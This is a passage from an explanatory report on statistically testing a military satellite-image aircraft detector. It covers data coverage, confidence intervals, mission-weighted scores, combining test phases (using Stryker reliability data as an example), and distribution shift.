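Supporters of coverage can cite the inclusion and exclusion experiments on RarePlanes, which were an attempt to choose the factors by their measured effect. Cody, Adams and colleagues propose setting the boundaries between levels at the points where a model's scores on the validation data change. This would make the levels more relevant, though the team should settle them before it sees any results from the independent test dataset. Both approaches tie the list of conditions to one model, and a later model may be sensitive to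 other conditions.

Coverage also gives every interaction the same weight, although some matter much more to the mission than others. In *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, a paper for the US Navy's weapons-safety organisation, Nagy (2021) suggests ranking the attributes of the training data as primary, secondary or tertiary. Nagy is especially concerned with data that go missing in operation, for instance because a sensor fails or a communication link drops. A test team can account for missing data by adding "missing" as a level. For a system that combines a camera with a radar, "radar missing, snow" would then appear on the list of interactions, and the team would notice if no dataset contained it.

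### CODEX and DataEval

The Virginia Tech National Security Institute (VTNSI) has put its methods into a free Python program, the Coverage of Data Explorer (CODEX), so nobody has to count thousands of combinations by hand. According to VTNSI's *CODEX* page, all the program's functions need a dataset, and some also need a training algorithm and a way to train and test models automatically.

CODEX needs only the datasets and their metadata to calculate the coverage of one dataset, compare two, and list the missing interactions. It can also build a dataset of a chosen size in which the interactions appear as equally as possible. If the team also has test results, CODEX can plot performance for each interaction. For the aircraft detector, the plot would show recall on snow at a steep angle separately from recall on temperate terrain at the same angle. Functions that train new models, such as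 the inclusion and exclusion experiments, require far more access to the contractor's work.

Lanus and colleagues describe how a commander might use the results to decide whether to use a model trained in the desert for a mission in the Arctic. The commander uses the model if its training data cover enough of the expected conditions, or another model if that one has better coverage. If gaps remain, the force collects or simulates more data, or the system alerts a person whenever it operates in one of the gaps. This is a sensible way to narrow the options, but the commander would still need test scores, because good coverage cannot make up for a badly trained model.

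The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme, or JATIC, develops open-source tools for testing models and datasets. Its dataset library, DataEval, includes a search for unusual images that can help testers find conditions nobody recorded. The search treats each image as a point in space, with similar images close together. By default, DataEval counts an image as covered only if there are at least 20 images in its neighbourhood, and the documentation cites a recommended minimum of 20 to 50.

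By default, the program adjusts the size of the neighbourhood so that a fixed share of the images, normally 1%, counts as uncovered. It will therefore flag about 100 images in a collection of 10,000, however good or bad the collection is. This is useful for choosing which images a person should look at first, but a result of "99% covered" in this mode follows from the setting and does not measure the collection's coverage.

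### Distances between images

Distance measures avoid some of the problems with levels. In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) study coverage for continuous quantities such as age or, for the detector, viewing angle. They count a point as covered if enough examples lie within a chosen distance of it. An angle of 44° is then close to one of 46°, even if a boundary between levels would separate them. The team still has to choose the distance and the number of examples, and decide how many degrees of angle are equivalent to a metre of resolution.

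Measuring distances between whole images doesn't require a list of factors. In the California study, Cody and colleagues used a network trained on ordinary photographs to summarise each satellite image, and calculated the distance between the northern and southern summaries. They set a limit for normal variation by splitting the southern images into groups and measuring the distances between the groups. The method doesn't need labels or access to the classifier, so an operator could apply it to new images as they arrive.

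Learning theory gives this idea some support. A standard result shows that a model's error in a new environment is at most the sum of three terms: its error in the old environment, the distance between the two environments, and a constant that depends partly on the model's complexity. A small distance therefore guarantees a low error only if the other two terms are also small. Because the sum is only an upper limit, the error may be high when the distance is large, but it need not be.

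In California, the northern images were on average only 0.3 units further from the southern images than groups of southern images were from each other, and the distances within each comparison varied by much more than that. The average would have been little help in spotting the drop in accuracy. The distances for single images were more informative. Northern images with aircraft that the classifier missed were 2.4 units further from the southern images than those with aircraft it found. For images without aircraft, the difference in distance between those it classified wrongly and those it classified correctly was only 0.1 units.

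As with the search for unusual images, the result depends on the network that measures similarity, which may react strongly to a colour change that doesn't affect the detector. A large distance also doesn't identify what is different about an image, whereas a description such as "snow at a shallow angle" can go straight into a request for new data.

In California, both methods flagged northern images with aircraft as unusual. Cody and colleagues proposed checking whether the two methods flag the same images. If they do, a team could use coverage to decide which groups of images to compare by distance. Otherwise, each method is detecting differences that the other misses, and the team should use both.

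## Estimating performance in each condition and combining the results

A test team that knows which conditions its datasets contain must still estimate performance in use from the scores. Suppose the government runs the aircraft detector on its independent test dataset, and the detector finds 475 of the 500 aircraft in temperate images and 30 of the 50 in snow.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's (2021) advice to defence evaluators distinguishes two ways a test score can mislead. If the mix of conditions in the dataset differs from the mix in use, the score is biased, and collecting more images with the same mix does not remove the bias. If the dataset is small, another sample of the same kind could have given a quite different score. Confidence intervals measure only the second problem.

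### Confidence intervals

The detector either finds an aircraft or misses it. If it has the same chance of finding each one, and the results are independent, the number found follows a binomial distribution. The observed share, *p*, estimates the recall. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would include the true recall in about 95% of repeated tests. One common version, the Wilson interval, works fairly well even for small samples and for scores near 100%:

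(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of aircraft, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Images | Aircraft found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | 475 of 500 | 95% | 93 to 97% |
| Snow | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46 to 72% |
| Both together | 505 of 550 | 92% | 89 to 94% |

The gap between temperate terrain and snow is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the snow result is imprecise, and the detector might find fewer than half of the aircraft on snow or more than two thirds.

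### Pooling and the mission mix

The pooled recall is 92% because 500 of the 550 aircraft are in temperate images. That proportion depends on which images the government could get and may not reflect where analysts will search.

Suppose a second detector finds 460 of the temperate aircraft (92%) and 45 of those in snow (90%). Overall, it also finds 505 of 550 aircraft, so a buyer who saw only the pooled figures would consider the two detectors equally good. In snow, however, the second detector misses 10% of the aircraft, while the original misses 40%.

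To estimate recall on a particular mission, the team multiplies the recall in each condition by the share of the mission's aircraft expected there, and adds up the results. If half the aircraft will be on snow and half on temperate ground, the original detector's expected recall is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. The rival's is 91%. The weights must be shares of aircraft, not of images, because half the images could show snow but contain only a tenth of the aircraft. To estimate precision, the team reweights the true positives and the false alarms separately, then divides the true positives by the sum of the two.

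The standard error of a reweighted recall is √(Σ *w*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *w* is each condition's weight. For the original detector this gives an interval of about 71 to 84%, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 aircraft in snow. The team can avoid this problem with stratified sampling, which means dividing the mission into conditions, called strata, and deciding in advance how many examples to collect in each. Collecting 275 aircraft in each condition, for the same total of 550, would have reduced the margin of error from about ±7 points to about ±3.

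The 77.5% also depends on the detector doing equally well on snow at steep and shallow viewing angles. The data cannot test this, because all the snow images have a steep angle. If half the aircraft on snow will appear at a shallow angle, and the detector might find anywhere from none to all of those, the overall recall could be between 62.5% and 87.5%, even before allowing for chance. The team can report that range or limit its estimate to steep angles.

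Planners may not know the mission mix either. MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests measuring performance on separate subsets when the likelihood of each condition is uncertain. The team can also show how the result depends on the mix. If a share *s* of the aircraft is on snow, expected recall is (95 − 35*s*)%, which falls below 90% when more than about 14% of the aircraft are on snow.

Even a correctly weighted average can hide a trained model's worst performance. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends assessing average and worst-case performance separately, possibly with different methods. A trained model's performance can change abruptly between tested points, so testers looking for its worst cases can use each result to choose a harder next test. They should keep those results out of the average, because examples chosen to make the model fail are not a random sample of those it would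 encounter on the mission.

### Sample size and multiple comparisons

To measure recall to within ±*h*, a team needs roughly 1.96²*p*(1 − *p*)/*h*² independent aircraft. It has to guess the recall, *p*, beforehand, and a guess of 50% gives the largest sample.

| Expected recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 865 |
| 60% | 93 | 369 | 2,305 |

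If the team expected 60% in every combination and wanted a margin of error of 5 percentage points in each, it would need 4,428 aircraft for the detector's 12 original combinations and 26,568 for the 72 that include resolution and aircraft type. Most programmes will have to accept wide intervals in some conditions or combine a few conditions.

A contract may instead require the contractor to show with 95% confidence that recall exceeds 90%. The smallest test that can show this uses 29 aircraft, and the detector must find them all. However, a detector with a true recall of 95% would pass this test only 23% of the time. Giving that detector an 80% chance of passing takes about 180 aircraft, with up to 11 misses allowed. Proving that failures are very rare takes far more aircraft.

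Earlier results can help the team decide which conditions to test most. The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) gives the example of a system that gains night vision between test stages. Most of the new testing should then compare day with night, with much less testing of sun and rain. Reducing the sun and rain testing is riskier for a trained model, because retraining it on night images could also change how it performs in rain.

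Testing more conditions also makes it more likely that at least one interval excludes the true value. The chance is 46% with 12 independent 95% intervals and over 97% with 72. The team can keep the overall chance at 5% or less by using 99.6% intervals for 12 conditions, but the interval for snow would then widen to about 40 to 77%. The lowest score is probably partly bad luck, as with the subgroups that a program finds automatically, so the team should confirm it on new images. If a detector's true recall were 90% in all 12 conditions and the team tested 50 aircraft in each, the lowest score would typically be about 83%.

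### Many images of the same scene

All these figures assume independent examples, which aircraft from one satellite pass are not. For groups of *m* aircraft, the effective sample size is about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same, as is nearly true of successive frames of one parked aircraft).

Suppose the 500 aircraft in temperate terrain came from 25 passes with 20 aircraft each, the 50 in snow came from 5 passes with 10 each, and ρ is 0.2. The effective sample sizes are then about 104 and 18, and the intervals widen to 89–98% for temperate terrain and 38–79% for snow.

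The team can estimate the uncertainty from the data by resampling whole passes with replacement thousands of times and recalculating the recall each time. With only five passes in snow, neither this method nor an estimate of ρ is reliable. Adding passes would help much more than adding aircraft from the existing passes.

The problem remains with Bayesian methods. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied a nuclear power plant safety system that had passed all its tests. They found that assuming the tests are independent can make the assessment extremely optimistic, because correlated tests may produce a long run of successes even when the software's failure rate is unacceptably high. Their alternative includes the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation and gives a more cautious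 limit.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels can make a score too low or too high. If 10 of the 500 objects labelled "aircraft" in the temperate images are fuel trucks, and the detector correctly ignored them, its recall is 475 out of 490, or 97%, instead of 95%. If the annotators overlooked 10 white aircraft in the snow images, and the detector missed them too, its recall in snow is 30 out of 60, or 50%, instead of 60%.

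The second error is more dangerous for a buyer because it hides failures. It is also quite plausible, since an aircraft that is hard for a person to see may be hard for the detector too. A confidence interval does not account for either error, and collecting more images with the same labelling mistakes would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

If two people label the images independently, the team can estimate how many aircraft both missed. If one finds 50, the other finds 48, and 40 are the same, the estimated total is 50 × 48 / 40 = 60. Together they found 58, so about two are missing. This estimate is usually too low, because the same aircraft tend to be hard for both people to spot. For a sample of images, the team could look for better evidence, such as a sharper photograph taken on the same day.

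The team should recheck a random sample of the images on which the detector and the labels agree, as well as the images on which they disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements mostly finds label errors that count against the detector, so correcting them tends to raise its score, while aircraft that both the detector and the labellers missed go unnoticed.

### Sharing information between conditions

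With 50 aircraft in snow, the team could estimate recall in snow from those aircraft alone or pool them with the other conditions. A hierarchical model is a compromise between the two. It assumes that recall differs between conditions but that the values come from a common distribution, whose average and spread it estimates from all the conditions together. Each condition's estimate then moves towards the average, and moves further when the condition has little data.

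In a simplified version, the estimate is *w* × (the condition's own score) + (1 − *w*) × (the overall average). The weight *w* is τ²/(τ² + *s*²), where τ is the spread between conditions and *s* is the standard error of the condition's own score. For snow, the score is 60% and *s* is about 7 points. If the average over many conditions is 85%, the estimate for snow is 68% when τ is 10 points and 81% when τ is 3 points.

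This usually reduces the average error over all conditions, but it makes the worst conditions look better. It also assumes that nobody had a reason to expect any particular condition to be worse than the others, which is doubtful here because the detector's training data contained no snow. The model could include whether the training data covered each condition, which would move the snow estimate towards other unfamiliar conditions and away from temperate terrain. The team would need several unfamiliar conditions to do this, and it should also report the unadjusted scores.

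### Combining test phases: the Stryker vehicles

A programme may have results from contractor, developmental and operational tests. The manual requires the operational test agency to use all the relevant data as much as possible. The simplest way is to report each phase separately, as defence testers have usually done with reliability. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) describes three ways of combining results from different phases.

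| Method | Procedure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting | Give each phase its own score and interval | None about how the phases are related |
| Hierarchical model | Fit one model to all phases, with terms for the differences between them | The phases differ in the way the model allows |
| Fixed discount | Count earlier results at a chosen fraction of their full weight | The team can judge how relevant they are |
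| Normalised power prior | Estimate that fraction from the data | Similar results are a sign of relevance |

The best-documented defence example concerns the reliability of vehicles, not a trained model. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues analysed 2003 tests of the Stryker, a US Army armoured vehicle with several variants on one chassis. The Army required an average of 1,000 miles between breakdowns serious enough to abort a mission. The vehicles had 131 such failures in 192,793 miles of developmental testing and 68 in 66,749 miles of operational testing.

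Their Bayesian hierarchical model gives each variant its own reliability, drawn from a common distribution. It multiplies every variant's reliability by the same factor to convert from developmental to operational conditions. The table shows estimated miles between failures in operational conditions, with 95% intervals.

| Variant | Operational miles | Failures | Operational data only | Both phases combined |
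|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle | 8,494 | 1 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Infantry carrier | 29,982 | 35 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Engineer squad vehicle | 3,771 | 13 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |
| Medical evacuation vehicle | 1,967 | 0 | At least 657 | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |

For the commander's vehicle, the combined estimate is much more believable. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman point out in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that none of the six commander's vehicles drove more than 2,000 miles in the operational test, and that the developmental figure was below 2,200 miles between failures. The model also gives an estimate for the medical vehicle, which had no failures and no developmental data, but that estimate relies almost entirely on data from the other variants.

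The results for the engineer and infantry vehicles are less reassuring. The combined estimate for the engineer vehicle lies outside the interval from its own operational data, and the infantry carrier's estimate moves from below the Army's requirement to above it. The model applied a common factor of 0.83, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.26, to every variant. But the three variants with the most operational failures, which include these two, achieved only 40 to 54% of their developmental miles per failure, so the common factor probably made them look better than they were. The combined and operational-only estimates are not exactly comparable, because only the combined model let the failure rate change with distance.

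Dickinson and colleagues call the combined estimates more accurate, but they do not check them against later field records. The estimates also depend on the choice of model. Fronczyk and colleagues also describe an invented vehicle programme in which the estimated reliability rises after every round of repairs, and they acknowledge that their model assumed this increase. *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (Krometis, Provost and colleagues, 2025) tests how each assumption affected the Stryker results and concludes that defensible results need careful, justified assumptions. The approach is still in use, and Liu (2026) proposes a similar model for vehicles that have no failures in operational testing.

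The Stryker analysis may not carry over well to a detector's recall. In a report on the Stryker tests, the National Academies distinguish measures that hardly depend on the situation from those that do. For example, a Stryker that fits into a transport aircraft during training will also fit during an operation. Effectiveness usually depends on the situation, as the detector's results in temperate terrain and snow show.

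### When to discount earlier results

Alyson Wilson, a co-author of the Stryker study, says test phases differ because engineers improve the system, the tests become more realistic, and soldiers replace the test engineers. There is also reason to discount a trained model's earlier score, because the contractor may have retrained the model or tuned it to the test images, and the annotators may have followed different rules.

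Trained models are much easier to retest than vehicles. A team can run the final detector on every stored image, often in a few hours, whereas nobody can repeat the Stryker's 192,793 developmental miles with a modified vehicle. The team should rerun the detector instead of carrying over scores from earlier versions. The new scores apply to the final model, although leakage and unrepresentative images can still distort them. The team then needs to discount earlier results mainly for tests it cannot rerun, such as flights with analysts using the system.

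A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the team believes about the recall before the new test. Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, reviews such methods for pass-or-fail data, which suit systems that are too expensive to test often. Suppose the detector found 180 of 200 aircraft during earlier developmental flights over light snow, and then 30 of 50 in the operational test. If the team counts the earlier results at a fraction *a* of their full weight and otherwise treats all values of recall as equally likely, the estimate is

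(1 + 180*a* + 30) / (2 + 200*a* + 50)

| Weight of earlier results (*a*) | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 46 to 72% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 57 to 78% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 73 to 86% |
| 1 | 84% | 79 to 88% |

When the earlier results get full weight, the interval is narrowest but lies far above the 60% that testers measured in operational conditions, because the earlier results outnumber the new ones four to one. *Bayesian Methods*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), tells test teams to weight earlier data by their relevance and to avoid priors that leave almost nothing to learn from the operational test. Teams must also describe the planned analysis in the test plan and check how much the result depends on the prior.

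A normalised power prior estimates *a* from the data, which leaves less to the team's judgement, but the result still depends on technical choices. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) applied two versions of the method to a medical test for premature birth. One used an average of 4.4% of the information in the outside data, and the other used 21.6%. Two small datasets may also agree by chance, or because they share a flaw.

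In *A Framework for Using Priors in a Continuum of Testing*, Sieck and Krometis (2024) consider how priors should change as testing proceeds, including after a major change to the system. For the detector, a sensible rule is to give no weight to scores from a model that the contractor has since retrained, unless the team can show that the two versions behave alike in the condition concerned. The team should choose the other weights before it sees the operational results, and always report those results separately too. The drop from 90% to 60% is an important finding that a combined figure of 80% would hide.

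### Weighing errors by their consequences

Recall counts every missed aircraft equally, and accuracy counts a miss the same as a false alarm. The manual requires testers to evaluate the consequences of potential errors but provides no scoring method.

Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, describe a "safety score" for US Army weapons. Experts estimate the costs of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Dividing each cost by the sum of all four gives its weight in the score. To make the costs less subjective, Werner and colleagues suggest deriving them from the military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, or from the programme's criteria for scoring failures, such as those that defined an aborted mission for the Stryker. But these sources mainly sort failures into categories of severity, so somebody still has to decide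 how many minor failures are as bad as one serious failure.

A simpler calculation adds up the harm done by the errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 tiles, the detector missed 10 aircraft tiles and raised 20 false alarms, for an accuracy of 97%. If a lower threshold led to 4 misses and 80 false alarms, accuracy would fall to 91.6%. The lower threshold would avoid six misses but add 60 false alarms, so it would be better if one miss did more harm than ten false alarms. Users can probably judge whether this is the case more easily than they can assign an exact value to each outcome.

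The harm from an error may also vary with the type of aircraft and the condition. Mistaking a bomber for a transport plane may matter less than missing it altogether, and a miss may matter more in winter if no other sensor can see through the cloud. The team can calculate the expected harm in each condition and then apply the mission weights, as it did for recall. The team should set a separate limit for errors that the force would never accept in exchange for better results elsewhere, such as marking a hospital as a target, because thousands of easy successes could otherwise outweigh one such error in the total.

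## Testing on conditions absent from the training data

The aircraft detector's recall was 95% in temperate terrain and 60% in snow, and its training data contained no snow. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, states that deployed models are certain to encounter conditions missing from their training data. The Department of Defense therefore wants the independent test dataset to include new kinds of examples, to show whether a model is robust to changing conditions. It leaves the test team to decide which new examples to collect and what a good score on them would establish.

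### Three kinds of distribution shift

A labelled dataset pairs inputs, *x*, such as images, with right answers, *y*. Statisticians can write the probability of a pair in two ways, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

A change in the inputs alters P(*x*) but not the right answer for any given image. A bomber on snow is still a bomber, but a detector trained without snow has had no examples of bombers on snow. A military example is the US Air Force's missile recogniser, which failed on data from a new sensor with a different viewing angle.

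When class frequencies change, P(*y*) changes but each class looks the same as before. The Patriot air-defence system faced an extreme class imbalance in Iraq in 2003. *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, a flyingpenguin blog post that draws on the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, reports that Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 friendly flights in the first thirty days. Patriot may not have used a trained model, but the same arithmetic would apply to one. Suppose a classifier recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. On a test dataset with equal numbers of each, 99.9% of its missile warnings would be right. In those thirty days, it would have given 9 correct warnings and about 41 false ones, so its precision would have been 18%.

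Such errors can be fatal. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how, on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew fired at a British Tornado jet that they assumed was an Iraqi missile.

The third possibility is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the relation between an image and its correct label. Suppose a classifier labels tanks as friendly or hostile, and the enemy captures some of the buyer's tanks and starts using them. The tanks look the same, but "friendly" is no longer always correct. The classifier would still get an excellent score on images taken before the capture.

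If only the class frequencies change, the team can keep its measured recall and false-alarm rate and recalculate the precision. It needs new images if the inputs change, and new labels, even for old images, if the correct answer for a given image changes. Real shifts often combine these changes. In winter, for example, snow changes the background, and ground crews may also move more aircraft into hangars, so fewer appear in the images.

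### New sites and later dates

The most direct way to build a shifted test set is to collect images from places or years that the training data do not include. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten public datasets for this purpose. One contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. The team trained models on images from before 2013, tested them on images from 2016 and later, and reported the lowest accuracy among five world regions.

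| Task and measure | What was new | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | Later years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Wheat heads in overhead images, accuracy | Other countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Animals in photographs from fixed cameras, F1 | Other cameras | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| Tumours in tissue images, accuracy | Another hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |

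The table gives results for the standard models of the time. It overstates the effect of a typical shift because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops in performance. They left out others where the shift made no appreciable difference, such as one on recognising objects from cars in different places.

A model can also perform poorly on a region that is included in the training data. In one comparison on the land-use images, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. The training data covered both regions but had far fewer images from Africa.

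A good score at new sites supports a claim about other sites of the same kind, provided the team tested enough new sites. The animal dataset has 323 cameras, so its score on unfamiliar cameras is an average over many places. The tumour score comes from one new hospital, and it varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A ministry that tests the aircraft detector at one new airfield learns only about that airfield. It could test at ten airfields drawn at random from the list that analysts will search, and use the results to estimate performance on the rest of the list, though not very precisely.

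### Unfamiliar or just harder

A lower score on new data doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the drop. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which farmers grow more densely in some regions than in others. Crowded wheat heads are harder to find, so a model might do worse in densely planted regions even if it had trained on images from them.

To separate the two causes, the team needs to train a second model on data that include the new condition and test both models on the same kind of images. Koh and colleagues did this for the first two rows of the table. For the second models, they replaced some of the training images with images from the later years or the other countries, which kept the amount of training data about the same. The 48.6% and 63.3% are the second models' scores, so the drops in those rows are due to the missing training data. The last two rows compare different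 sets of test images.

For the aircraft detector, the contractor could replace some temperate training images with images of snow and retrain the model. Suppose the new model found 40 of the 50 aircraft in the snow test images, or 80%. About 20 points of the original 35-point gap would then come from the missing training data, and the other 15 from snow being harder to search. The ministry could reduce the 20-point part by paying for more snow images, but might need another sensor to reduce the rest. With only 50 aircraft, this split would be very rough. The comparison also leaves fewer snow images for testing, because the team can't test on the ones it gives the contractor for training.

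### Another sensor

MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests building test sets with data from a new sensor, which may have different noise, or with threats absent from the earlier data. The best-controlled test records the same scenes with the old and new sensors at the same time, so that only the sensor changes. If the testers use separate flights, a difference in the scores could also come from the weather or the targets.

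The result applies only to the sensor tested. A detector that works on a second satellite's images may still fail on a third's, and robustness to sensors is not a single quantity that one test could measure. If the force plans to buy imagery from five companies, the test set should include images from all five.

### Graded corruptions

Collecting new images is expensive, so testers often alter the ones they have. They add blur, noise or haze in steps, run the model at each step, and plot its score against the strength of the corruption. MIT Lincoln Laboratory calls this plot a robustness curve. The labels stay valid as long as a person could still recognise the aircraft. The laboratory prefers a model that still meets the required performance under larger changes, even if it does slightly worse on the unaltered images.

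*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared image classifiers with people on images distorted to different degrees. The models were usually more accurate than people at the mildest levels, but their accuracy fell as the distortion increased. Their mistakes differed most from people's on blurred images, so an analyst cannot safely use how difficult a blurred image looks to predict whether the detector will get it wrong.

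Software can imitate some real problems better than others. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the reporter Katrina Manson described how sea spray on a drone boat's lens interrupted an algorithm's tracking of a ship. A tester could draw droplets on stored images, but splashing a real camera would be a better test. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also recommends changing the real scene where possible, because altered pixels are difficult to relate to physical conditions.

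A good robustness curve is weak evidence of how a model will handle other shifts. Koh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models withstood corruptions but not a change of dataset. They also cite a study in which a training method that improved robustness on a standard set of photographs consistently reduced it on real satellite images. The aircraft detector has a real weakness if it fails after a slight blur, but even if it withstands heavy blur, the team still doesn't know how it will perform on snow.

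### Holding out a whole condition

Testers can also simulate a new condition by leaving one they have data for out of the training set, as in the Virginia Tech experiments on RarePlanes. Those experiments ranked factors, but the same method can estimate how well a design performs under conditions absent from its training data. For the aircraft detector, the contractor could train a version without desert images and then test it on desert images.

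The result applies to the design and the training method, and only indirectly to the delivered detector, which has trained on desert images. The result is useful when the team has no images of a condition it is worried about, such as snow. If a version trained without desert images fails in the desert, the team has good reason to expect the delivered detector to fail in snow. Success in the desert would be weaker evidence that the detector will work in snow, because snow may differ more from temperate terrain than desert does.

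The held-out condition must really be unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of such tests does not address pretrained models. If the contractor started from a general-purpose image model, that model may already have trained on thousands of desert photographs.

Choosing the final settings can also spoil the test. If the contractor chooses the version that does best on the desert images, those images no longer test the model on unseen conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method for unfamiliar conditions is incomplete without a rule for choosing between the models it produces. Koh and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning on a third group of data, such as photographs from cameras in neither the training nor the test set.

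Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods on seven collections of datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results. Koh and colleagues tried three special methods, which generally brought no improvement. The main exception was a dataset of online comments, on which one method raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 56% to 70%. These results are more than five years old, and newer methods may do better, but the results are still a good reason to test a model even when the contractor describes its training as "robust".

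### Separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar examples

If the team pools familiar and unfamiliar examples, the mix of images alone can determine whether a model passes. The aircraft detector's pooled recall of 92% would meet a requirement of 90%. If the test set had only 200 aircraft in the familiar temperate terrain instead of 500, and recall in each condition stayed the same, the detector would find 220 of 250 aircraft, or 88%, and fail.

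A low score in familiar conditions suggests a fault in the model or its training, because that score measures whether the model learned what the contractor tried to teach it. A low score in conditions absent from the training data, such as snow, may mean only that the force should not use the model in those conditions until the contractor has retrained it.

The score on familiar conditions is also easier to generalise, because the team can list those conditions and weight them to match the mission. The unfamiliar conditions it tests are only a few of the many that could occur, and a recall of 60% in snow is not an estimate of recall in sandstorms or on flooded airfields. It is better to report a separate score for each unfamiliar condition, by name, than to average the scores.

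MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests that the accuracy requirement may be lower for data far from the training data. This is sensible if the ministry sets the lower requirement before the test and bases it on what the users need. Otherwise, a contractor could argue after a bad result that the condition was unusual enough to justify a lower requirement.

The team can divide the images by comparing their metadata with the contractor's, as it does when it measures coverage. It should also report borderline cases separately, such as a condition with only three training images.

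### Predicting the unfamiliar score from the familiar one

In Recht and colleagues' experiments, models that scored higher on the old images also scored higher on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found a strong correlation of this kind for many models and several distribution shifts, including the land-use images in WILDS. The correlation was weaker for the tissue images and for some artificial corruptions.

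A test team could use this pattern to judge a contractor's model. Suppose the team runs ten publicly available detectors on its temperate and snow images and finds that recall in snow rises steadily with recall in temperate terrain. If the contractor's detector does much worse in snow than others with similar temperate recall, it may rely on something that snow hides, such as the colour of the grass around a runway. The team needs labelled snow images for this comparison. Without them, it might expect whichever of two detectors does better in temperate terrain to do better in snow too, but it could not tell how well either would do there.

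Even the ranking of models by test accuracy can be wrong for new conditions. In Li and colleagues' radar study, the network with the highest test accuracy also relied most on the background, which suggests it may perform poorly in new scenes.

Accuracy on familiar images is an even worse guide to how well a system can flag unfamiliar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) measured this ability in versions of an image classifier trained in different ways. Among versions with accuracy up to about 76% on familiar images, the more accurate ones tended to flag unfamiliar images better (correlation 0.38). Above 76%, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). If the ministry wants the detector to warn analysts about unfamiliar images, it has to test those warnings directly.

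### Predicting accuracy without labels

Images from the field are plentiful but few are labelled, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from the images and the model's outputs alone. The simplest method is to average the model's confidence in its answers. If the average is 90%, the predicted accuracy is 90%.

The Air Force's missile recogniser shows how badly this can fail. If Maj. Gen. Simpson's estimate was right, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 65 percentage points. The Defense One article does not report how accurate users believed the program was.

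The article reports that the program "performed well" under perfect conditions but gives no score for them, so the size of the drop is unknown. It also does not give the number of images or missiles, or explain whether 25% was the share of missiles found or the share of correct answers. Defense One called the change "a subtle tweak", which is hard to accept because three things had changed at once.

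A more careful method first uses labelled data to correct the confidence scores. Suppose 80% of a detector's marks on familiar images are right, and 80% of all its marks on those images have a confidence above 0.7. If only 50% of its marks in the field are above 0.7, the predicted precision there is 50%. This works only if confidence and correctness are related in the same way on the familiar images and in the field. The method would also fail for a model that is confidently wrong on new data, as the missile recogniser was.

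Other methods measure how familiar new images are to the network. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested one on radar images of vehicles. The researchers trained 50 versions of a model and checked whether versions were more accurate when the method classed more of the test images as familiar. Of the radar datasets, only MSTAR showed a statistically significant correlation, of 0.30 to 0.36 depending on the settings. Even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy. The experiment compared versions of a model on the same images, so it doesn't show whether the measure would detect a drop in accuracy when conditions change. But it offers little support for using such a measure in place of labels.

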